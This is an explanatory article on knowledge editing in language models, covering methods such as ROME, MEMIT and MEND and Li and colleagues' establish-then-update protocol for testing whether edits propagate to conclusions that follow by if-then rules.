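# Testing whether language models learn rules as well as facts: establish-then-update protocols for knowledge editing

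## What is knowledge editing, and why does it matter whether a model has learned rules?

Knowledge editing changes what a language model answers about a chosen fact without retraining the whole model. A language model is a neural network that continues text by predicting what comes next, and it learns many facts from its training text, some of which go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that still favours Theresa May over Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers look for ways to replace one fact and leave everything else unchanged.

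A problem for knowledge editing is that changing one fact can require changing others. Someone who learns that Franklin came from London, not New York, will also stop placing him in the USA. Whether an edited model makes the same adjustment depends on whether it learned a rule connecting cities to countries or a long list of separate answers.

### How a model answers a factual question

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). This is the researchers' notation, and a language model contains no table of triples. To test whether a model has learned a fact, researchers turn the subject and relation into a question or an unfinished sentence and compare the model's output with the object. For example, *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) turns the subject "United Kingdom" and the relation "head of government"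 into a sentence about the country's prime minister that stops before the name.

The answer comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find which of these parts recall facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity. Then they scrambled the subject's name with random noise, after which the model usually no longer answered "Seattle". In a third run they kept the noise but restored one piece of the original activity, to see whether the right answer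 came back. Over 1,000 statements, the scrambling lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, mostly through the feed-forward parts. On this evidence, the middle feed-forward layers work something like a lookup table that takes in an encoding of "Space Needle" and returns properties of the Space Needle.

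That picture is useful but unsettled. In their survey *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) call the organisation of knowledge in these models largely enigmatic, and cite researchers who doubt that the feed-forward parts "store" facts in any ordinary sense. They also point out that studies of how models store knowledge mostly look at individual facts, not at how facts relate to each other. This second gap matters more for the question of whether models learn rules.

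### What counts as a good edit

An edit keeps the subject and relation of a fact and replaces the object, so (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson) becomes (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak). Mitchell and colleagues held that an edited model should give the new answer to the edited question (reliability), give it to rewordings of that question (generality), and answer unrelated questions as before (locality). *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses nearly the same three criteria, but calls the third "specificity". Li, Arous and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Dependencies in Fact Editing for Language Models*, use "specificity" more broadly to mean that an edit covers rewordings of the fact and also leaves other facts unchanged.

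None of these demands covers the conclusions that depend on an edited fact. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) consider an edit that moves Rome from Italy to France. The Colosseum is then in France too, the language spoken in Rome probably changes, and there are more consequences than anyone could list. Propagation is the spread of an edit to such conclusions. If a model applied rules, one edit could replace hundreds of separate ones.

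### Ways to change a fact

**Fine-tuning** continues ordinary training on the new fact. Each step calculates the gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to make the wanted answer more probable, and changes the weights slightly in that direction. With only one example to learn from, the model tends to overfit. It may give the new answer to questions about other subjects, or give it only when the question uses the example's exact wording.

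**MEND**, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, uses small auxiliary networks to reshape that gradient before it reaches the weights. These networks are trained separately on many sample edits, with an objective that rewards the right answer to a reworded question and penalises any change in the model's output on an unrelated one. A weight matrix with d rows and d columns has a gradient with d² entries, and d can be around 10,000, so processing the full gradient directly is impractical. But the gradient from a single input position is the product of two vectors of length d, so MEND's networks need to handle only 2d numbers at a time.

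**ROME** and **MEMIT** locate the part of the model that seems to recall the fact and change it directly. ROME comes from the Space Needle study. It treats one feed-forward weight matrix W as a memory that maps keys (encodings of subjects) to values (encodings of their properties). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the key k for "Space Needle", searches for a value v that makes the model predict "Paris", and then sets

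Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

C summarises the keys already in use and is estimated from Wikipedia text. The new matrix maps k exactly to v and, of all the matrices that do so, disturbs the existing memories least. ROME edits one fact at a time and only in one direction, so an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not alter "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

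*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which builds on ROME by spreading the change over several layers and fitting thousands of new facts together with the old ones. GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model from 2021, got the new answer right 96.7% of the time after 10,000 edits with MEMIT, and 21.0% of the time when ROME applied the edits one after another. A successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored where the editor changed the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a 2023 paper, reported surprising differences between locating a fact and editing it.

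**Editing by prompt** puts the new fact in the text that the model reads before the question and leaves the weights unchanged. In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) added 32 worked examples to the prompt, a method they call IKE. Some examples repeat a new fact, some apply it to a reworded question, and some show an unrelated question keeping its old answer. The prompt takes up room, and *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) identifies this as the method's limit when there are many edits. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tries to get the same effect from a much shorter prompt. Because the new fact is in the prompt, drawing a conclusion from it is closer to reading comprehension than to recall, a difference that matters when testing whether a model has learned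 rules.

Zheng and colleagues compared most of these methods on GPT-J, using false facts such as the wrong city for a landmark. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model gave the intended answer a higher probability than the alternative.

| Method | Edited question: new answer | Reworded question: new answer | Similar subjects: old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
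| Fine-tuning | 99.9 | 96.4 | 11.9 |
| MEND | 90.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 |
| ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| New fact in the prompt, no examples | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |

The first column barely distinguishes the methods, since almost any method can make a model repeat a sentence. Fine-tuning does poorly in the last column. But a method could score 100 in all three columns and still fail to update anything that follows from the edit.

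### Stored and derived conclusions

An if-then rule is a general statement that two kinds of premises together yield a certain kind of conclusion. Li and colleagues use the rule that if a person is from a city, and the city is in a country, then the person is from that country. Franklin (Roosevelt, in their data) is from New York, and New York is in the USA, so the rule yields the derived conclusion that Franklin is from the USA.

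But a model can produce the sentence without deriving anything. Its training text may have linked Franklin and the USA so often that the model stored the conclusion as one more fact and recalls it without using any facts about New York.

A model asked for Franklin's country may answer "the USA" because it has stored that answer or because it derives it from Franklin's city. Questions about the current facts can't distinguish these cases, because both methods give the same answer. Changing Franklin's city to London can test whether the model uses a rule, provided it has also learned that London is in the UK. A model that derives the country will then answer "the UK", while one that relies on the stored answer will still answer "the USA", because the edit didn't change that answer.

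There is some evidence that models store conclusions instead of deriving them. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, took 3,000 chains of two to four facts and counted how often the first and last items appear in the same paragraph of Wikipedia. More than two thirds of the pairs did so at least once. "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared together 35,435 times, so a model could guess the citizenship of the person who runs Twitter with little need to work out who that is. The researchers then identified the neurons in GPT-J that mattered most to each answer, and found less overlap between the chained question and its component questions when the first and last items often appeared together. This fits the idea of a shortcut, but the evidence is thin because the overlap was only about 3 to 4% in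 every condition at their main setting, and the differences were fractions of a percentage point.

The behaviour of edited models is harder to explain away. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-J could answer 40.5% of such chained questions before any edit. ROME then changed one or more facts in each chain. Although 88.3% of these edits succeeded, the model answered only 7.4% of the chained questions in line with the new facts. Ju and colleagues attribute roughly a fifth of such failures to stored conclusions. These are old and small models, and later methods such as *ChainEdit* (2025) aim to carry edits through to their consequences. Even so, most failures had some other cause, so a wrong answer after an edit is not enough to show that the model had stored the conclusion. The edit may have failed, or the model may never have known which country London is in. Li and colleagues therefore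 record what the model knows before editing it.

### An older problem from databases

Database researchers faced this problem decades before language models existed. They call a logical constraint between pieces of information a dependency, and a database that enforces its dependencies stays consistent when an entry changes. Li and colleagues give an example. When Tim Cook replaces Steve Jobs as head of Apple, Cook's employer should change from IBM to Apple, and the head of Tesla should stay the same. A database with an explicit rule can update Cook's employer without changing anything else. A language model has no explicit list of its dependencies, so nobody can look up in advance what an edit will disturb.

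For a standard of good behaviour Li and colleagues went back to Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, which asks how a store of knowledge should absorb information that contradicts it. Dalal lists six principles, of which they take three:

- **Irrelevance of syntax.** The result must not depend on how anyone phrased the old knowledge or the new. Telling a system that Franklin "originates from" London should have the same effect as telling it that he "is from" London.
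- **Persistence of prior knowledge.** As much of the old knowledge as possible should survive. Dalal measures this by counting: the revision flips the truth of as few basic statements as it can. If a system holds that a is true and b is false, and then learns that b is true, it should keep a.
- **Primacy of new information.** Where old and new conflict, the new wins.

Li and colleagues map the first two onto specificity. They map the third onto the demand that conclusions follow their premises, which is a looser fit. Dalal's wording requires only that the revised knowledge conform to the new information. The conclusions come along for free, because Dalal identifies a body of knowledge with the states of the world it allows, and whatever follows from the knowledge is true in all of those states. A language model offers no such guarantee. (Maintenance of consistency, one of the three principles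 they leave out, would arguably have suited the purpose as well. A model that puts Franklin in London, London in the UK and Franklin in the USA has a consistency problem.)

Logicians disagreed about how to treat a stored conclusion. Dalal held that adding a consequence to the database as an extra entry must not affect later revisions. Nebel defended methods that do depend on the form of the entries against this kind of criticism, arguing that they can be understood as giving more weight to what the database states explicitly. The Franklin test fits Dalal's view, because it requires the model to drop "Franklin is from the USA" when the city changes, however firmly the model holds it as a separate fact.

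## How does the establish-then-update protocol work?

Li and colleagues' protocol repeats the Franklin test many times under controlled conditions. They give a model a few dozen facts and a rule, question it, change some of the facts, and question it again. The first round of questions shows what the model had learned before the edit.

### The knowledge set

Each run uses one knowledge set, which combines an if-then rule with a list of facts. The rule has two premises and one conclusion:

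If (P₁ and P₂) then I.

P₁, P₂ and I are sentence templates with slots for types of things instead of names. In the Franklin rule, P₁ is "[Person A] is from [City A]", P₂ is "[City A] is located in [Country A]", and I is "[Person A] is from [Country A]". Filling the slots with names turns a template into a statement, such as "Franklin is from New York".

The facts are either specific or unrelated. Specific facts have the form of one of the rule's premises, such as (Franklin, city, New York) and (New York, country, USA). They also include (London, country, UK), which becomes relevant to Franklin only when the edit changes his city to London. Unrelated facts, such as (Demi Moore, child, Rumer Willis), come from elsewhere in the data and have nothing to do with the rule.

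Li and colleagues write S for the specific facts, U for the unrelated facts and I for the derived conclusions (the same letter as in the rule). A mapping T turns each statement into a question and its answer. For example, T(Franklin, city, New York) is the question "Which city was Franklin from?" with the answer "New York".

### The establish phase

In the establish phase, the model receives the knowledge set and may learn it by any method or do nothing. A fine-tuned model trains on the knowledge set, while an unedited model relies on whatever it learned from its original training text. Because the protocol evaluates only the model's answers, it can compare methods that work in very different ways.

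The researchers then ask about every specific fact, unrelated fact and conclusion, and store each question q with the model's answer M(q). This record is the model's "established knowledge":

Q = {(q, M(q))}.

The record includes mistakes. If the knowledge set puts Alan Turing in London and the model answers "Manchester", then "Manchester" goes into the record.

No question tests the rule directly, so correct conclusions are the only sign that a model has learned it.

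### The update phase

The researchers make several copies of the established model and edit each one differently. For each copy, they choose specific facts to change and use the rule to work out which conclusions should change as a result. They give the copy only the changed facts. For example, if an edit puts Franklin in London, they don't tell the copy that he is now from the UK. Then they question the copy again.

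The protocol makes each edit in a separate copy of the same established model. A bad edit in one copy therefore can't damage another, and a single record of the established model's earlier answers works for all of them.

In the main experiments, each knowledge set has 24 specific facts, 5 unrelated facts, 1 rule and 12 conclusions. The researchers make three edited versions, each with new answers to 20 randomly chosen specific facts, and arrange the edits so that no fact contradicts a conclusion. Only four specific facts keep their old answers in each version, so the test is closer to replacing most of a small database than to correcting one entry. Few conclusions should therefore stay the same. If each conclusion has two premises of its own, as the numbers 24 and 12 suggest, the four unedited facts can support at most two unaffected conclusions.

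For one later analysis, Li and colleagues reduced the knowledge set to six facts and three conclusions, then edited four of the facts, which changed two of the conclusions. They wanted to see whether a method could update the conclusions that follow from edited facts when it didn't also have to keep many simultaneous edits apart.

### The seven measures

All the measures use the exact-match score, which is the share of questions on which the model's answer is identical to a target answer:

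EMS(M, D) = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[M(q) = a].

D is a set of questions with target answers, |D| is the number of questions, and the sum runs over every pair (q, a) in D. The term 1[M(q) = a] is 1 when the model's answer matches the target and 0 otherwise.

The test is strict, so a model that answers "New York" when the target is "New York City" scores 0. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou et al., 2026) uses the same formula but also reports F1, a more lenient score that gives credit for shared words. Both words of "New York" appear in the target (precision 1) and they cover two of its three words (recall 2/3), so the F1 score is 2 × 1 × (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8.

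The seven measures differ in which questions they cover and in where the target answers come from.

| Measure | Label | Questions | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish rate for facts | Est.S | All specific facts | The answer in the knowledge set |
| Establish rate for conclusions | Est.I | All derived conclusions | The answer that follows by the rule |
| Update rate for facts | Upd.S | Changed facts | The new answer |
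| Update rate for conclusions | Upd.I | Changed conclusions | The new answer that follows by the rule |
| Consistency rate for unedited specific facts | Cons.NS | Specific facts that nobody edited | The model's own earlier answer |
| Consistency rate for unrelated facts | Cons.U | All unrelated facts | The model's own earlier answer |
| Consistency rate for unaffected conclusions | Cons.NI | Conclusions that should not change | The model's own earlier answer |

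The researchers calculate the establish rates once, on the established model. They calculate the other five on each edited copy and average the results. (The printed formula for this last step is a sum, but the accompanying text calls it an average, and a sum of three percentages could exceed 100.)

The establish and update rates measure correctness, while the consistency rates measure only whether an answer stayed the same. A model that puts Turing in Manchester before and after the edit counts as consistent, but if it switched to London, the right answer, it would count as inconsistent. A model that never changes its answers scores 100% on all three consistency rates and close to zero on the update rates, so neither kind of score means much on its own.

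Scoring a model against its own earlier answers was already common practice. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) called this "retain accuracy" in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. They argued that an edit should leave every other answer unchanged, because people who use a model in production may have analysed and tested its answers at length. Comparing the model's answers with the true facts would miss some changes. If an edit ruins ten right answers and fixes ten wrong ones, the model's accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed. De Cao and colleagues also measured the loss of accuracy, but the seven measures include nothing equivalent for facts that should stay the same. Researchers still use the older convention. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026), for example, defines specificity on one standard dataset as the preservation of the model's original predictions.

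Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) had already tested the consequences of edits in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*. They changed a model's verdict on statements such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and checked whether its verdict on "A viper has a brain" changed accordingly. They also checked that its verdict on similar but logically independent statements, such as one about the viper's venom, stayed the same. But their data paired each statement with a consequence without stating the rule that connected them. Li and colleagues stated the rule and made it part of what the model has to learn. Stating the rule let them work out which conclusions each edit should change and which it should not.

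Li and colleagues describe Cons.NS as a measure of damage to specific facts that nobody edited, but their formula needs correcting because it includes the recorded answers to all the specific facts. As written, it would penalise every successful edit, since a model that has learned the new answer no longer repeats the old one. Their results rule out this reading, because a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 99% of the changed facts and still scored 77% on Cons.NS. With 20 of 24 facts changed, the formula as written could hardly have given it more than 17%.

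### A worked example

This invented example is small enough to score by hand. It uses the Franklin rule, with four specific facts, one unrelated fact and two conclusions. The only edit moves Franklin from New York to London. The model learns his new city but still places him in his old country.

| Question | Correct before | Model before | Correct after | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin's city | New York | New York | London | London |
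| New York's country | USA | USA | USA | USA |
| London's country | UK | UK | UK | UK |
| Turing's city | London | Manchester | London | Manchester |
| Demi Moore's child | Rumer Willis | Rumer Willis | Rumer Willis | Rumer Willis |
| Franklin's country (conclusion) | USA | USA | UK | USA |
| Turing's country (conclusion) | UK | UK | UK | UK |

The seven scores are:

- **Establish rate for facts:** the model gets three of the four specific facts right and misses Turing's city, so 3/4 = 75%.
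- **Establish rate for conclusions:** it gets both countries right, so 2/2 = 100%.
- **Update rate for facts:** it gives the new answer to the one changed fact, so 1/1 = 100%.
- **Update rate for conclusions:** Franklin's country should now be the UK and the model answers "USA", so 0/1 = 0%.
- **Consistency rate for unedited specific facts:** it repeats its earlier answers about New York, London and Turing's city, so 3/3 = 100%. The wrong answer "Manchester" counts in its favour.
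- **Consistency rate for unrelated facts:** it repeats "Rumer Willis", so 1/1 = 100%.
- **Consistency rate for unaffected conclusions:** it repeats that Turing is from the UK, so 1/1 = 100%.

This is an excellent edit by the older standards, since the model learned the new fact and its other answers stayed the same. Only the update rate for conclusions reflects the fact that the model now places Franklin in both London and the USA. The model answered that London is in the UK both before and after the edit, so it had both premises but did not combine them.

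In Turing's row, the model puts him in the UK although it has his city wrong. It may have stored his country as a separate fact, or it may have derived the UK from Manchester, which is also in the UK. The score is the same either way, so a correct conclusion does not show whether the model derived it.

The consistency rates matter more for a different kind of failure. Suppose the edit had made the model answer "UK" to every question about a country. Its update rate for conclusions would rise from 0% to 100%, because "UK" is now the right answer for Franklin. But the model would also say that New York is in the UK, and its consistency rate for unedited specific facts would fall to 67% (2/3). A high update rate for conclusions is therefore evidence of rule-following only if the answers that should have stayed the same did.

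### How the researchers built the dataset

To run the test on a large scale, Li and colleagues needed connected facts and rules that describe the connections. Existing editing datasets had facts but no rules, so the researchers extended one of them, zsRE, with Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples.

zsRE stands for zero-shot relation extraction. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) introduced the dataset, originally to teach programs to find facts in a sentence by answering questions about it. It appeals to editing researchers mainly because it has several wordings for each relation. Workers saw four sentences with the subject replaced by X and the answer underlined, and wrote questions about X that fitted all four. The question "Where is X?" would be too loose for the relation between a place and its country, because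 "North America" could also be an answer. Other workers then tried to answer the questions from new sentences, and Levy and colleagues dropped any question template that failed too often. They kept 1,192 templates for 120 relations, about ten for each.

Li and colleagues looked for triangles among these relations. They took two facts with an entity in common, such as (Calgary, country, Canada) and (Calgary, continent, North America), and searched Wikidata for a relation between the other two entities, in this case the one that places Canada in North America. The search produced about 2,500 triangles. Some of the relations had no questions yet, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote about 900 question-answer pairs for them. The researchers kept just over 700 after removing pairs with bad grammar and pairs whose writer had misunderstood the relation.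 Workers also rewrote groups of questions as templates, turning "In which country is Calgary located?" into "[City A] is located in [Country A]".

Any side of a triangle can serve as the conclusion, with the other two as premises, so each triangle gives three candidate rules. The Calgary triangle gives these:

- If a place is in a country, and the place is on a continent, then the country is on that continent.
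- If a place is in a country, and the country is on a continent, then the place is on that continent.
- If a place is on a continent, and a country is on that continent, then the place is in that country.

The last of these rules is plainly bad, since it implies that Calgary is in Mexico. There were about 7,000 candidates, and the researchers needed people to weed out rules like this. More than 100 workers took a qualification test, and the researchers selected the seven best. Two of these annotators judged each rule, deciding whether its premises meant that the conclusion must be true, was likely to be true, was unlikely to be true, or must be false, or whether they didn't help in deciding. In a first round, about 2,000 rules received at least one favourable judgement. In a second round, the researchers kept only the rules whose conclusions both annotators thought must be true or were likely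 to be true. This left about 530 rules, roughly one in thirteen of the original candidates.

A rule therefore had to be plausible, but it did not have to be logically valid. Li and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a knowledge base under its user's control should follow whatever rules the user provides. To make the test resemble realistic use, they removed rules that defy common sense, such as the rule that a person from a country must have been born in its capital. They kept the rule that if a character is from a novel and a person created the character, then that person wrote the novel. Their example for this rule uses Sherlock Holmes and *The Adventure of the Three Students*, which is a short story, so the templates apply types such as "novel" loosely.

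The finished dataset has 159,264 question-answer pairs and 1,106 knowledge sets. Each set has three edited versions with 20 changes in each, so the full test involves 66,360 changed facts. Li and colleagues don't break down the number of question-answer pairs, but it comes to exactly 144 per knowledge set, which matches 24 specific facts and 12 conclusions in each of four versions, one original and three edited.

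The dataset is called DepEdit in the preprint and StandUp in the abstract of Li and colleagues in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics papers. The two abstracts describe the same protocol and findings in nearly the same words.

Much of this work can now be automated. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues collect facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and use a program called AMIE3 to search them for regularities. A language model then writes questions from the resulting rules. One example uses the rule that spouses share a nationality. After an edit that makes the actress Valerie Hobson Australian, the benchmark includes a question about her husband's nationality. The method takes little human effort and extends easily to new subjects, but the automatic steps can lose the link between rule and question. In one published sample, the rule concerns pages that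 share a thumbnail image, but its question is about Carl Sagan's occupation. An edited model's answer to that question would reveal nothing about the rule. The benchmark also has no establish phase, so a wrong answer may mean only that the model never knew the other premise.

### Three ways of asking the questions

Li and colleagues ask about the specific facts in three settings to test whether a model still gives the new answer when the question is reworded. The settings differ in whether the wording changes between editing and testing, and in whether facts with the same relation share a question template.

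| Setting | Wording when the model learns the fact | Wording in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording, diverse templates (CQ_DT) | Which city was Franklin from? Turing was from which city? | The same two questions |
| Same wording, uniform templates (CQ_UT) | Which city was Franklin from? Which city was Turing from? | The same two questions |
| Different wording, diverse templates (ICQ_DT) | Which city was Franklin from? Turing was from which city? | Which city did Franklin originate from? Which city was Turing from? |

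CQ stands for consistent questioning and ICQ for inconsistent questioning, while DT and UT stand for diverse and uniform templates.

CQ_DT is the easiest setting to interpret because the model gets exactly the same questions twice. Comparing it with ICQ_DT shows how much a method depends on the wording. If the update rate for facts is much lower in ICQ_DT, the edit tied the new answer more to a particular wording than to the fact itself.

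Uniform templates create a different difficulty, because only the name distinguishes one question about a person's city from another. An edit that ties "London" to the words "Which city was ... from?" will then also change the answer for Turing and everyone else. With diverse templates, differences in wording help to keep the facts apart, so a method can look more precise than it is. Comparing CQ_DT with CQ_UT shows how much the method relied on those differences.

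These settings apply a looser version of the principle Dalal called irrelevance of syntax. He required the same result from any two logically equivalent descriptions, and criticised rival schemes that treated a database differently depending on whether it listed a and b as two entries or as the single entry "a and b". Logic alone can't establish that "was from" and "originated from" mean the same thing, so the test depends on the judgement of the workers who wrote and checked the questions. Someone who originated from one city may well have considered himself from another.

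The researchers did not use the fourth combination, different wording with uniform templates, so the experiments can't show whether the two difficulties make each other worse. They might for a method that depends heavily on the form of a question.

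## What did the first experiments find?

In the first experiments, which Li and colleagues published in 2023, models learned new facts well but got most of the conclusions wrong. The researchers tested two models, BART and GPT-2 XL. BART, from 2020, had 110 million weights, and De Cao and colleagues had already used it in their work on editing. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, was the model in the Space Needle study. The researchers first had to train it on questions and answers, because it had learned only to continue text. Both models were small and already dated, so the scores don't measure how current models perform.

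The researchers compared fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT with an unedited model and with random guessing among the answers that occurred in the two phases. They ran MEMIT only on GPT-2 XL.

MEND worked poorly when used to edit one model repeatedly, so for the update phase the researchers applied it to models already fine-tuned on the knowledge set. Its establish rates measure how well it taught facts to the original model, while its update and consistency rates measure its effect on a model that already knew nearly all of those facts. This makes MEND's scores hard to compare with MEMIT's.

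### Learning and changing the facts

These are the results for GPT-2 XL with diverse question templates, in percent.

| Method | Wording in the test | Facts established | Changed facts updated | Unedited specific facts kept | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Same | 98.66 | 99.28 | 77.36 | 40.38 |
| MEND | Same | 33.51 | 49.50 | 98.29 | 64.15 |
| MEMIT | Same | 34.14 | 85.16 | 58.06 | 94.15 |
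| Fine-tuning | Different | 85.91 | 95.72 | 59.69 | 40.38 |
| MEND | Different | 20.70 | 32.14 | 87.95 | 64.15 |
| MEMIT | Different | 14.36 | 56.38 | 56.84 | 94.15 |

With the same wording, fine-tuning taught the model almost every fact and change, but the model then repeated only 40.38% of its earlier answers about unrelated facts. MEMIT preserved 94.15% of those answers but was much worse at teaching. After fine-tuning, BART kept only 15% of its answers about unrelated facts.

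MEMIT's low establish rate is puzzling because the method had previously put 10,000 facts into GPT-J with 96.7% success. Here it failed on about two thirds of 24 specific facts, but then made 85.16% of the changes in the update phase. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. The low establish rate also affects how to read MEMIT's consistency rate for unedited specific facts. If only 34 of every 100 earlier answers were right and the model repeated 58 of the 100, then at least 24 of the repeated answers were wrong.

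MEND has the opposite profile. It kept 98.29% of the unedited specific facts, but half of its edits didn't take.

Every editing method did worse when the questions were reworded. MEMIT's update rate fell from 85.16% to 56.38%, so in many cases it had tied the new answer to one form of the question. Fine-tuning's update rate fell by less than four points on GPT-2 XL but from 89.88% to 61.20% on BART. Its resistance to rewording on GPT-2 XL therefore came at least partly from the model, and doesn't show that fine-tuning teaches the fact itself. Li and colleagues rank MEMIT above MEND in both phases, which is correct when the wording stays the same, but MEND established more facts when the questions were reworded (20.70% against 14.36%).

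Uniform templates lowered MEND's update rate from 49.50% to 43.26% on GPT-2 XL, while fine-tuning and MEMIT lost at most about two points on either model. The consistency rate, the share of unedited specific facts that a model keeps, fell further. Fine-tuned GPT-2 XL kept 77.36% of these facts with diverse templates but 66.13% with uniform ones. For MEND on BART, the rate fell from 65.43% to 47.51%. The setting was meant to expose this kind of error, in which an edit that moves Franklin to London also changes the model's answer about Turing's location.

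### Most conclusions did not follow

The update rate for conclusions is the score that matters most for the question of rules. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Conclusions established | Changed conclusions updated | Unaffected conclusions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.41 | 8.65 | 8.62 |
| BART, unedited | 11.59 | 7.15 | 100.0 |
| BART, fine-tuning | 17.80 | 6.53 | 16.69 |
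| BART, fine-tuning with rule training | 17.84 | 6.57 | 18.40 |
| BART, MEND | 14.92 | 10.99 | 47.08 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 19.99 | 9.70 | 38.44 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with rule training | 19.99 | 9.70 | 38.44 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 12.91 | 11.73 | 62.04 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 0.54 | 0.68 | 94.15 |

Fine-tuned GPT-2 XL got 98.66% of the specific facts right but only 19.99% of the conclusions. After the edits, it got 99.28% of the changed facts right but only 9.70% of the changed conclusions, about one point better than random guessing. Fine-tuned BART did worse than guessing and slightly worse than unedited BART. MEND had the best update rates, but they were only around 11%.

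MEMIT scored 0.54% and 0.68%, too far below random guessing for a failure to learn the rule to be the whole explanation. Random guessing has an advantage because it picks from a short list of answers in the expected form. Unedited GPT-2 XL got only 0.10% of the conclusions right, and presumably lost many points because its wording differed from the targets. MEMIT seems to have left those answers unchanged.

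Li and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing consistency rates. MEND kept 62.04% of the unaffected conclusions and 64.15% of the unrelated facts, and MEMIT kept 94.15% of both. Li and colleagues infer that these methods treat a conclusion like any unrelated fact, and so don't connect it to its premises when they edit. The inference is reasonable, though MEMIT's two identical figures come from different sets of questions, so the match is either a coincidence or an error. MEMIT's high rate also isn't evidence of success, because over 99% of the conclusions it had established were wrong.

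The researchers also tried to teach the rule through an extra form of fine-tuning, in which the model received two premises and learned to produce the conclusion. This raised the update rate for conclusions from 6.53% to 6.57% on BART and changed nothing on GPT-2 XL. Li and colleagues took this to suggest that language models "do not internalize If-Then rules expressed in natural language".

The GPT-2 XL result in the preprint is suspicious because the scores for rule training and ordinary fine-tuning are identical to two decimal places in all three columns. The test had 13,272 conclusions (12 for each of 1,106 knowledge sets), so a single answer changes the establish rate by about 0.008 percentage points. Two separately trained models would have to agree to within one correct answer to both score 19.99%, and they would also have to match on the other two measures. Someone may have copied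 a row by mistake, or the extra training may never have affected the model that the researchers tested. The BART rows differ slightly, so they are safer evidence that rule training didn't help.

Even on BART, the training task differed from the test. In training, the model drew a conclusion from premises in its input, but the test question didn't include the premises. A model could do well on the training task without learning to recall Franklin's city before naming his country. These results alone therefore don't settle whether models can learn rules.

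### Does learning a premise help with its conclusion?

Li and colleagues split the problem in two to find out what was going wrong. An editor that changes Franklin's city to London must find the weight change that makes "UK" the answer about his country, although the edit mentions only London. It must also combine that change with the one for his city, and the two might conflict.

They tested for a conflict first, by comparing the gradients, or directions of change, for a premise (g₁) and its conclusion (g₂). Their cosine similarity is

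cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|).

The similarity is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. A small step of size η along g₁ changes the log-probability of the conclusion's answer by roughly η(g₁ · g₂). If the similarity is positive, learning the premise also makes that answer slightly more likely.

| Pair | Average cosine similarity |
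|---|---|
| A fact and its rewording | 0.77 |
| A premise and its conclusion | 0.52 |
| Two facts with similar wording | 0.51 |
| Two random facts | 0.35 |

Li and colleagues concluded that updating a premise together with its conclusion should be about as hard as updating two facts with similar wording. Fine-tuning handled similarly worded facts well, updating 97.98% of the changed facts on GPT-2 XL with uniform templates. The main obstacle therefore seemed to be finding the right change for the conclusion when the editor has only the new premise, rather than conflict between the two changes.

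But 0.52 is hardly different from 0.51, so the logical link between premise and conclusion added almost nothing to the similarity. Shared wording could account for all of the similarity, since questions like "Which city was Franklin from?" and "Which country was Franklin from?" differ by one word. The analysis can't separate the effects of logic and wording, and it gives averages without any measure of spread.

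Later work supports both the measure and this worry about it. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared the gradients of related facts in GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2, then edited the models with ROME and MEMIT. An edit to one fact tended to carry over more to a related fact when their gradients were more similar, with a correlation as high as 0.85. The points fell into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attributed to successful and failed edits, so part of that correlation may come from the gap between the clusters. They also caution that the correlation does not establish a cause.

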